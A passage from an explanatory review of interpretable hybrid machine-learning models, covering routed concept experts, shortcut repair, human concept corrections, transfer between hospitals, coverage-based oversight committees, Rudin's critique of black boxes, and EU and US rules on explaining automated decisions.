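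It would help if each expert had a recognisable specialty, such as seabirds or birds in autumn plumage, but evidence from a different kind of system suggests that it may not. Many large language models also contain experts, which are opaque networks that share the work to save computation. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 text features that best predicted when each expert would be active. In the model gpt-oss-20b, each expert's features fell into about 11 unrelated groups of meaning. A single clear domain would give one group, and random assignment would give about 17. Descriptions that combined several features scored 0.49 at predicting an expert's activity, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on individual words. The comparison with hybrid predictors is loose, because experts in language models don't have to be readable, but it gives a reason to test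 whether the way a selector divides inputs makes sense to people before naming its experts.

Even a short, sufficient rule can mislead a reader about the model. Zhong and colleagues designed explanations with a similar effect, so that lenders could justify decisions without revealing their models to competitors. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It can tell a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses people with an income below $5,000 who are 20 or younger. Every applicant who fits that description is refused, so the explanation is sufficient, and Zhong and colleagues count it as completely faithful. The applicant may still conclude that age played a part, apply again at 21 with the same income, and be refused again.

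## Can the explained part be used to correct the model or move it to new data?

Readable experts can help a developer find a fault in a black box, correct individual predictions and adapt a classifier to another hospital's X-rays. Ghosh and colleagues reported all three uses in 2023. The experts were most useful for finding the fault. For the gains from correction, the researchers assumed a person who never makes mistakes. In the X-ray study, they retrained the routing for the new hospital, so the results don't show how a hybrid behaves when nobody notices that the data have changed.

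### Repairing a network that relies on the background

In the waterbird experiment, Ghosh and colleagues put most landbirds in front of forest or bamboo and most waterbirds in front of oceans or lakes. The black box learned to use the backgrounds, which explains why it did much worse on waterbirds with land backgrounds than on those with water backgrounds (67% against 96%) and why an expert's rule included "forest".

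Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe the repair in three steps in *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They first read the rules to find the background concepts. They then fine-tune the black box with metadata normalization, a set of extra layers that estimate how much each feature depends on the background and subtract that part. If a forest raises a feature by 2 units on average, these layers subtract 2. Finally, they train a new concept predictor and new experts on the repaired network and read the rules again. The new experts were right on 89% of waterbirds on water and 91% of those on land, and the rules no longer included background concepts.

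Ghosh and colleagues modified the network, although in the introduction to their main paper they describe this as fixing the shortcut by modifying the rule. Modifying the network was sensible. The experts learn to copy the black box and the residual uses its embedding, so deleting "forest" from one rule would leave the shortcut in the rest of the system.

The workshop paper also compares the result with other methods for removing shortcuts. Of these, GroupDRO, which trains on the loss of the worst-performing group, did best on that group.

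| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| GroupDRO | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Repaired black box | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| New experts, covered images only | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| New experts and residual | 90.2% | 92.1% |

The repaired black box is on average nearly five points more accurate than the hybrid built from it. A developer who only wanted to remove the shortcut could use the experts to diagnose it and then discard them. An average over all groups can't be lower than the accuracy of the worst group, so the last two rows contain an error or an unexplained change of test set, and the hybrid's small lead over GroupDRO is weak evidence.

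The final check of the rules is less informative than it seems, because after the repair every background concept fell below the 70% threshold for passing a concept to the experts. The new rules couldn't have mentioned a forest even if the network still made some use of it. There is better evidence that the repair worked: accuracy was similar on land and water, and the background had become harder to detect from the embedding.

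The method can find only shortcuts that someone has put on the concept list. The usual list of 108 bird attributes doesn't include "forest", and Ghosh and colleagues knew which backgrounds to add because they had created the problem themselves. If a hospital's neural network relied on a mark left by one type of scanner, someone would have to suspect the mark and label it before any rule could include it.

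Editing the rule directly would take less work, but it can sharply reduce accuracy. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) includes a test in which beds mostly appear with cats in the training images and with dogs in the test images. When the researchers set the misleading concepts for the affected class to zero without retraining, the accuracy of an ordinary linear concept model collapsed. This could happen if, for example, "cat" supplied two of the three points that a typical bed scored for the class "bed". Without those points, most beds would score higher for some other class.

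### Correcting concepts one image at a time

A person can also correct the concepts for a single image without changing the model. Ghosh and colleagues simulated this on the bird photographs by replacing predicted concepts with their recorded values, starting with those the expert weighted most heavily. They did this for all the photographs, then for only those handled by the last two experts, which tend to get the harder cases. In the second test, with the transformer, correcting 20 concepts per photograph raised accuracy from 91% to 96%.

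The gain probably refers to all the photographs the experts cover, since the starting figure of 91% matches their accuracy on that whole set. Out of 1,000 test photographs, the experts cover 950 and get about 86 wrong. A rise to 96% would then mean that corrections to the last two experts' cases fixed about 48 of those errors. If so, routing gives a reviewer a useful shortlist, since more than half of the experts' mistakes are among the cases that two of the six experts handle.

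However, the recorded values make the test too easy, because they are the majority values for each species and so reveal part of the answer. The corrections also have no direct effect on photographs that go to the residual, which does not use concepts. A correction can help with one of these only if it changes a selector's output so that the photograph goes to an expert instead.

### What if the person is wrong?

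Real people miss many errors and introduce new ones. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people on two tasks: telling two species of sparrow apart and spotting fraudulent emails. Each task came with a model that used six concepts. About a third of the participants who could edit the concepts never did.

| Task | Wrong concepts that people changed | Right concepts that people changed |
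|---|---|---|
| Sparrows | 33% | 5% |
| Emails | 22% | 9% |

People changed wrong concepts much more often than right ones, but right ones are far more common. The bird concept predictors described earlier get about 95% of values right. At the sparrow rates, people who reviewed 1,000 such values would fix about 17 of the 50 wrong ones and spoil about 48 of the 950 right ones. For the edits to improve the concept values overall, the share of wrong values, w, has to satisfy

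0.33 × w > 0.05 × (1 − w)

which means that w must be above 13%. For the emails, it must be above 29%.

This calculation probably underestimates professionals, because the participants were members of the public and some of their edits may have been experiments. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) supports the second reason, since experts in its user study split their edits almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features to see how the model behaved. However, Bogani and colleagues chose sparrow photographs that clearly showed all six features, so hidden wings or bellies can't explain the mistakes.

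Participants still chose the right sparrow species more often when they had changed at least one concept (88%) than when they hadn't (79%), although this may be because more motivated people edited more. On the emails, where it is more subjective whether a concept is present, accuracy was about the same with edits (82%) and without (83%).

In *REC-CBM* (2026), a model that grades students' written answers through rubric concepts, deliberately wrong edits reduced accuracy from 70% to 27.5%. Edits that match the true concept values can also introduce errors. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), strengthening the concepts recorded as present raised accuracy on the birds from 76.5% to 83.2%, fixing 61% of the model's errors but making 10% of its correct predictions wrong.

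Routed experts may be especially sensitive to wrong corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that the model with fewer opaque paths around its concepts gained more from right corrections and lost more from wrong ones. An expert in "route, interpret, repeat" has no such path apart from leakage, so nothing else in its input can offset a wrong correction.

Corrections also work less well when the model was trained on noisy labels. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped a share of the bird labels at random before training. A few wrong corrections did little harm to models trained on clean labels but much more to those trained on noisy labels. Correcting every concept gave 99.8% accuracy after clean training, 95.7% with 20% noise and only 53.1% with 40% noise, which is below the 74.3% that the clean model reached with no corrections.

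One response is to ask for fewer corrections. Park and colleagues first correct the concepts with the highest model uncertainty, which works for a single label predictor as well as for a hybrid. A model can also learn when to hand a concept to a person, but Pugnana and colleagues found no advantage in doing this for bird concepts with simulated people who made mistakes.

### Moving the experts to another hospital

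Radiologists' rules should hold in more than one hospital, even if the images look slightly different. Ghosh and colleagues tested this idea in a 2023 chest X-ray study presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI. They trained and tested the hybrid on 220,763 frontal X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, then moved it to Stanford's CheXpert collection. The three tasks were to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs), cardiomegaly and edema.

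CheXpert came without concept labels, so the method makes its own:

1. Take a small sample of Stanford X-rays with known diagnoses and run the old black box on them.
2. Keep the X-rays that it diagnoses correctly, and treat the old concept predictor's outputs as labels for them.
3. Train a new concept predictor on these X-rays together with the unlabelled ones.
4. Fine-tune the selectors, experts and residual for five passes through the labelled sample.

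The second step relies on the assumption that the concepts are trustworthy if the diagnosis is correct. This is a reasonable filter, but a network can reach the right diagnosis with some concepts wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues used 2.5%, 5%, 7.5%, 10% and 15% of the Stanford training data. They moved only the first three experts, because the later ones handle the harder cases. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole black box on the same images, also for five passes. The experts' AUROC was about 5% higher on average for effusion and cardiomegaly. With 2.5% of the data, they reported that the experts needed 0.0065 trillion operations and the black box needed 776 trillion, about 120,000 times as many.

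The setup of both comparisons favours the experts. Their AUROC excludes the X-rays that no expert handled, while the black box had to diagnose every one. Fine-tuning an entire deep network on a small sample is also a weak baseline. Retraining only its last layers would take less compute and be less likely to overfit. It would also show whether the experts' advantage comes from the concepts or just from adjusting fewer parameters.

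The computing cost seems to leave out most of the work. A total of 0.0065 trillion operations is 6.5 billion, which is enough to pass no more than a few X-rays through a network of this size. Yet the published algorithm computes concept scores for every X-ray in the new collection, and each score requires a pass through the network. A training step costs roughly three times as much as a simple pass, so fine-tuning the black box on 2.5% of the images for five rounds costs about as much as

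0.025 × 5 × 3 = 0.375

passes through the whole collection. Computing the concept scores takes at least one full pass, which is more than twice as much. The experts themselves are very cheap to retrain, and a developer who has already stored the embeddings can benefit from that. But the complete procedure, as written, may cost more than fine-tuning the black box on the smallest sample.

### What happens to coverage when the data change?

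We can't tell from the X-ray study, because Ghosh and colleagues retrained the selectors at Stanford to meet coverage targets set in advance, so the coverage there partly reflects those targets. They retrained the selectors even in the version that left the experts unchanged, because they considered it essential for sending each X-ray to the right expert.

On new data, a selector that hasn't been retrained could defer more or less often than before. Suppose it accepts a photograph only when the score for "striped wing" is above 0.8 or below 0.2. If blur lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.6, the selector defers the photograph, which is the cautious response. But if a new camera adds 0.2 to every score, a photograph that used to score 0.65 now scores 0.85, and the selector accepts it. Coverage then rises because the concept predictor has become less reliable. "Route, interpret, repeat" does not train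 selectors to defer unfamiliar images.

Some evidence supports the cautious response. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that concept predictions became much more uncertain when noise was added to bird photographs. A selector that takes soft concepts could learn to defer such cases. A tree or rule list that takes hard concepts can't, because it treats a score of 0.55 as a plain "yes".

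The skin-lesion results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest the opposite. They trained the black box on only the first of the two lesion collections. On the second, the experts' coverage was higher (94% against 90%), but AUROC was 0.11 lower for both the experts and the black box. They don't state whether they refitted the selectors, so it is unclear whether old rules were used for more of the new cases. Either way, the higher coverage did not indicate that the rules had become more reliable.

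With readable rules, a person can work out the effect in advance. The model for predicting reoffending defers everyone under 24, so it would defer more often in a younger population, whether or not its rules still held for older people. If instead the population stayed the same but people over 30 with no prior crimes started to reoffend more often, the rule covering them would apply to the same people but be wrong more often. Monitoring coverage would reveal the first change, but detecting the second would require data on outcomes.

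Deferring an unfamiliar case to the residual may not help either, since the residual learned from the same old data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* presents a model that does nearly the opposite of a routed hybrid. For each concept it adds an opaque correction, which it multiplies by

1 − H(p)

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty, from 0 when the model is sure to 1 when p is 0.5. The opaque part therefore has less influence when the concepts are uncertain, whereas a hybrid tends to send uncertain cases to its opaque part. With noise in 5% of the pixels and a quarter of the bird concepts available, this model was right on 29.7% of photographs, against 24.1% for a similar model without the multiplier. Both had scored about 74% on clean photographs, so the multiplier recovered only a little of the loss.

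Corrections by a person helped more, but how much depended on the model's design. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that when they corrected every concept, a plain concept bottleneck became as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because the corrections replaced everything its label predictor received. Models with an opaque path around the concepts didn't recover fully, since the noise still reached the label through that path. The study didn't include routed hybrids, but the same reasoning suggests that corrections would work only for images that reach an expert, not for those that stay with the residual. The person must also be able to recognise the concepts in the degraded image.

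Other work tries to adapt the model while it is in use. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that concept models built on large pretrained networks can match ordinary classifiers on the original data but often fall behind when the data change. If the adaptation alters the label predictor, however, the model may no longer use the rules that someone checked before deployment. For classifiers that can decline to answer, Rabanser and Papernot recommend domain adaptation or giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new data.

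Before retraining, a developer can run the old hybrid on a small labelled sample from the new source and measure each expert's coverage and accuracy. The labelled X-rays that Ghosh and colleagues used for fine-tuning would be enough for a first test.

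## Can partial coverage support trust or oversight?

Partial coverage can reduce the work of oversight, because people can check a rule once, before the system goes into use, and then spend their time on the cases that no rule decides. The protection this gives depends on where the errors occur. In the bird system from "route, interpret, repeat", most errors occur on photographs that come with explanations.

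### Certify the rules, review the rest

Ferry and colleagues suggest that because rule lists are readable, someone might be able to certify that the hybrid works properly in the region the rules cover, which should contain most of the cases it will meet. A committee of domain experts might have to verify the black box's decisions on the remaining cases. This takes time, but less as coverage rises. At 70% coverage, which HybridCORELS reached on census data without losing accuracy, the committee would review 3,000 of every 10,000 cases.

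An inspector can learn a lot from a rule alone, without any data. For example, one rule in the reoffending model predicts that people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend. The inspector can tell exactly who matches it, what the model will predict for them, and whether the law allows a decision that depends on age.

Checking how often the prediction is right is a separate task that requires past cases with known outcomes. Every rule in the reoffending model is easy to read, but the model is wrong for nearly a third of people. HybridCORELS's certificate of optimality doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the best available list may still predict poorly.

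For images, an inspector has to test the concept predictor on photographs as well as read the rules, even with the bird tree of Schwartz and colleagues. In "route, interpret, repeat", the selectors are also opaque, so no one can work out which photographs the rules will decide.

### How many errors would the committee see?

Suppose the committee reviews only deferred cases, and the system is the convolutional version of "route, interpret, repeat" for birds. It covers 90% of photographs. The experts are right on 86% of those, and the residual is right on roughly 66% of the rest, by the earlier estimate. For 10,000 photographs this gives:

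covered: 9,000 × 0.14 = 1,260 errors

deferred: 1,000 × 0.34 = 340 errors

The committee would see 340 of the 1,600 errors, or 21%. The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 27%. Even if the committee corrected all 340, the system would be 87.4% accurate, which is less than the 88% the original black box achieved without review.

Deferral does help the committee find errors, since 1,000 photographs chosen at random would contain only about 160. But a selector that learns to find likely errors can do much better. When Geifman and El-Yaniv let their network decline a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, its error rate fell from 6.79% to 2.43%. For 10,000 images, that means 679 errors in total and 219 among the answered images, so about two-thirds of the errors were in the declined tenth. The comparison is rough because the task was easier and the two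 error rates may come from separately trained networks. Still, there is reason to expect a difference, because the selectors in "route, interpret, repeat" mostly favour images on which an expert can copy the black box, whether or not the black box is right.

A simple condition shows when reviewing the deferred cases is enough to reach half of the errors:

deferred error rate / covered error rate = coverage / (1 − coverage)

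For the deferred cases to account for half of all errors, their error rate would have to be three times that of the covered cases at 75% coverage, and nine times at 90%. In the bird data, it is only about 2.4 times as high.

The error rates that Heile and colleagues measured for single trees show how much this varies. The table applies these rates to 10,000 cases, assuming for illustration that each tree covers 90% of the cases.

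| Data set | Errors among covered cases | Errors among deferred cases | Share the committee sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 61 | 118 | 66% |
| Bike rentals | 141 | 149 | 51% |
| Wine | 420 | 195 | 32% |
| Home-equity loans | 2,303 | 364 | 14% |
| Criminal records, reoffending | 2,843 | 362 | 11% |

The scheme works well when the readable part is very accurate, as it is for phishing websites. It works worst for loans and reoffending, where a decision can do the most harm to the person. Those outcomes are hard for any model to predict, so both the readable part and the black box often make errors.

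The type of error matters as well as the number. Suppose a skin-lesion system makes the same 1,600 errors, and the most serious are 50 missed cancers. If 40 of these are among the deferred lesions, the committee would see 80% of them but only 21% of all errors. But if the experts handle most of the cancers, the committee could see very few of the serious errors. A developer therefore has to count serious errors separately for the deferred lesions and for those the experts handle.

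The committee also makes mistakes. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) criticises systems that treat deferring to a person as a safe fallback, because people's accuracy varies with their expertise and familiarity with the task. On the deferred birds, the committee replaces answers that are right 66% of the time. Its members remove 140 errors if they are right on 80% of these photographs, but add 60 if they are right on only 60%.

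He and colleagues simulated unreliable people by randomly changing between 10% and 50% of the labels, and their proposed system remained robust. But real people probably make more of their mistakes on difficult images, which are also the ones a hybrid tends to send them.

### Finding errors through the rules

A developer can still catch some of the 1,260 errors among the covered birds. When many cases share a rule, the developer can measure each rule's accuracy on past cases and send the less accurate rules for review. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* gives an example of a rule list that uses survey answers to predict whether a child will commit an offence. The last column below converts its figures into errors per 10,000 children.

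| Rule | Children covered | Rule accuracy | Black-box accuracy | Errors by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 561 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 224 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 260 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 124 |

The last three rules cover 16% of the children but make 52% of the errors. A reviewer who checked those 1,600 children would see about 600 of the 1,170 errors. The rules together cover 99.7% of the children, but that figure doesn't show where the errors are concentrated.

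The same list also makes a reasonable hybrid for the committee scheme. If the developer keeps only the first rule, it covers 84% of the children with no loss of accuracy. The black box makes about 500 errors on the rest, so the committee would see nearly half of all errors.

Readers can also notice when a rule makes no sense. As printed, the first rule predicts no offence for children whose friends have never broken into a vehicle or building and who *have* been attacked with a weapon. That is unlikely to describe 84% of the children in the survey, so the "yes" is probably a misprint for "no" or a mistake in preparing the data. Anyone who knows the subject could spot this quickly, but the same mistake could go unnoticed for years in a random forest.

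Correcting a rule also affects every case it decides, while a committee that corrects a deferred case usually fixes only that case. This advantage is weaker in "Route, interpret, repeat", which extracts a separate rule for each photograph. If a rule has dozens of conditions, too few photographs may meet them all to estimate the rule's accuracy.

### Rudin's case against black boxes, and her hybrid

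Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who co-authored the multistage defer trees, is the best-known critic of black boxes in important decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects mainly to explanations that people attach to a black box afterwards. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and someone who doesn't know which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

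A hybrid with 90% coverage also leaves 10% of cases unexplained, but the user knows which ones. Because the rules directly produce the decisions they explain, Rudin's objection applies only if a developer adds an approximate explanation for the cases deferred to the black box.

Rudin also argues that a black box is often unnecessary. For tables with meaningful columns, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models once the data are well prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance far more than changing the algorithm. A developer could miss such improvements by sending difficult cases to a hybrid's black box instead of investigating why they are difficult.

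One of Rudin's examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1% of these entries contain a typing error and the errors are independent, about 73% of people have at least one, since

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73

Rudin compares COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, with a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences that had similar error rates on records from Broward County, Florida. Ferry and colleagues' hybrid model for the same county sends 57% of people to a random forest. Before using that hybrid, a court should ask whether a readable rule list could decide those cases just as well.

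Rudin discusses two possible legal requirements. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would make an organisation that introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepts that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, but says she had not found such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

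In the 2026 paper, Heile and colleagues accept that ensembles are more accurate than a well-optimised single tree on some data. They offer their hybrid for those cases and conclude that "even when complex models are necessary, they need not be fully opaque."

The two positions differ in emphasis but are compatible. The clearest gaps in the 2026 results are for tasks such as detecting spam, classifying wine and predicting house prices. On home-equity loans, the single tree was less than a point behind XGBoost, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Under Rudin's stricter requirement, a lender with those results would have to use the tree rather than a hybrid. The requirement wouldn't apply to spam filtering, because it isn't high-stakes.

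Heile and colleagues also describe sequences whose last model is another small tree or an explainable boosting machine, which adds up readable curves for single features and pairs of features. Every decision is then readable, though probably with some loss of accuracy. When the last model is XGBoost, specialising it for the deferred cases makes it smaller. But on the ten datasets they list, it still needed more than half as many questions as before to decide a deferred case, so it remained opaque.

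### What a coverage figure leaves out

Coverage is an average over past cases. Ferry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute it exactly for future cases, because that would require knowing the full distribution of the data. The only practical method is to estimate it by counting the covered cases in a sample. If a hybrid covers 900 of 1,000 test cases, the 95% interval for its coverage is about 88% to 92%, assuming new cases come from the same population.

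This matters more to a committee planning its workload than to a person awaiting a decision. The hybrid's output can include which part made the decision, so nobody has to infer it from the average. If the rules are in a readable list, people can find out beforehand which part will decide their case. For example, no rule in the reoffending model applies to anyone under 24. Averages are a bigger problem for accuracy, because a figure of 86% for all covered cases may combine a rule that is nearly always right with one that is little better than a guess. Publishing the accuracy of each rule, as in the list about children, would solve much of this problem.

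A second weakness is that coverage gives every case the same weight. Suppose a bank's rules decide 9,000 loans of €2,000 each, and its black box decides 1,000 loans of €100,000 each. Coverage is 90% by number of loans but about 15% by value, since the rules decide €18 million out of €118 million. In medicine, the unusual patients who go to the black box may also be those a wrong answer would harm most.

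A developer can discourage deferral in important cases by raising only the deferral penalty for those cases. The training objective of Heile and colleagues lets each case have its own weight, but raising that weight doesn't have the same effect, because it multiplies the penalties for errors and deferrals alike. Doubling it leaves the balance between them unchanged and mainly makes extra questions more worthwhile for that case.

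Even then, a readable rule might decide the important cases less accurately than the black box would. A patient with a dangerous disease may reasonably prefer a correct diagnosis without an explanation to a wrong one with an explanation. Ferry and colleagues' committee is a better solution here, because if the most important cases are in the residual, experts check them, provided the committee has enough time for each.

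Developers can also make coverage look better than it is. If a lender's rules decide 500 of 1,000 complete loan applications, coverage is 50%. Counting another 4,000 incomplete forms that the system rejects automatically would raise coverage to 90%, but the rules would still decide only half of the complete applications.

Building on Rudin's weaker requirement, a developer could report the accuracy of the hybrid, the black box and the best fully readable model on the same cases, along with coverage for each important type of decision. For the lender, coverage among refused applicants would be more informative than coverage among all applicants. Coverage by group would also help, because a hybrid can leave some groups without readable reasons. The developer already has the results needed to calculate these figures, so publishing them would take little extra work.

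### Do people trust readable answers too much?

Pan and colleagues' survey suggests that some people prefer a prediction with a readable reason even when they know it is less likely to be accurate. Participants chose between a rule and a black box for predictions about income, credit and reoffending, after seeing the estimated accuracy of both. Each person answered 12 of 18 questions. Pan and colleagues analysed 144 of the 154 responses, excluding those that failed validation questions.

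About 80% of participants tolerated a rule whose accuracy was up to 4% lower than the black box's in relative terms. At 5%, about another 20% of them no longer did. But at least 30% still chose the rule when its accuracy was 25% lower. If the black box is right 80% of the time, such a rule is right 60% of the time and makes twice as many errors.

These people did not necessarily trust the rule too much, because they had seen its accuracy and may have thought that getting a reason was worth some loss of accuracy. They were mostly students of computer science and business, and their choices had no consequences for them. The survey didn't measure whether they could tell a right prediction from a wrong one. In a real system, users may see the rule without its accuracy, and then they cannot deliberately trade accuracy for a reason.

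The study by Bogani and colleagues comes closer to measuring oversight. Participants left most of the wrong concepts unchanged, so making a step readable doesn't ensure that anyone will find the mistakes in it.

Neither study tested whether a rule makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. A direct test would show reviewers the same wrong predictions, half with the rule and half without, and compare how often they object. It should also test how reviewers interpret the word "covered" in a hybrid, since they could take it to mean "safe" when it means only that a readable model made the decision.

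A committee can protect itself by checking a random sample of covered cases. Suppose it has time to review 1,000 of the 10,000 bird photographs, and chooses 800 deferred ones and 200 covered ones. It would find about 300 errors (272 deferred and 28 covered), compared with 340 if it reviewed only deferred photographs. It would also have an estimate of the experts' error rate, 14% give or take 5 points, and would notice if that rate rose sharply. This seems worthwhile despite the 40 missed errors, because without the sample the committee would have no information about nine-tenths of the decisions.

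### What is a person owed when the black box decides?

The main legal duties to give reasons don't distinguish between the interpretable and black-box parts of a hybrid. Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of certain kinds of high-risk AI system. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

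Credit is a good example because systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. The right in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Software that diagnoses disease from scans is usually high-risk under a separate category, medical devices, so Article 86 would not cover many of the medical hybrids in this field.

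The start date is not entirely clear because the EU postponed parts of the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the postponed parts in the amended *Article 113*, so on a plain reading it already applies.

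However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, and for systems on the Annex III list they apply only from 2 December 2027. An organisation could argue that until then no system counts as high-risk under Article 86. Others could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the Act as applying in part, with full effect in 2028.

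EU data protection law already gives people a related right when a decision is fully automated. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side.

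This partly answers a doubt Rudin raised in 2018, when it was unclear whether the same law required explanations to be accurate or faithful to the model. A readable rule meets the court's standard if the company also includes the earlier rules that the person didn't match. For a case deferred to the black box, the court indicated that it may be enough to tell people the extent to which a change in their data would have led to a different result. A lender can find this out by rerunning the black box with altered inputs, without understanding how it works.

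Rudin considers counterfactual explanations, such as "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt," too weak for important decisions. They describe the smallest change in the data, but the easiest change for one applicant may be very hard for another. They also don't help a decision-maker who has relevant information that the model lacks. The law therefore accepts a weaker explanation for applicants deferred to the black box than applicants covered by a rule would get.

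Sending deferred cases to a committee changes which rights apply. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that the data protection provision on automated decisions covers only those made without a person, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part. If the committee really decides, only the decisions made by rules are fully automated, and those are the easiest to explain. Article 86 would still cover the committee's decisions when they are based on the system's output.

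US credit law has more detailed rules about the reasons themselves. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

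These requirements have no exception for black boxes, so "the system deferred your case" would not be an adequate reason. The lender would have to identify the factors that led the black box to refuse, usually with an approximate method such as SHAP, and Rudin's objection that the explanation may not match the model would then apply. Interpretable rules don't remove every risk either, because a lender can still add an irrelevant condition to its stated reason, like the age limit in the example from Zhong and colleagues.

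A lender could avoid much of the difficulty by letting the black box approve applications but never refuse them. Readable rules would decide some refusals, and a person would decide every deferred application that the black box did not approve. That person would have to judge the application independently and record their reasons. If they just followed the black box's score, the lender would again have to explain the score.
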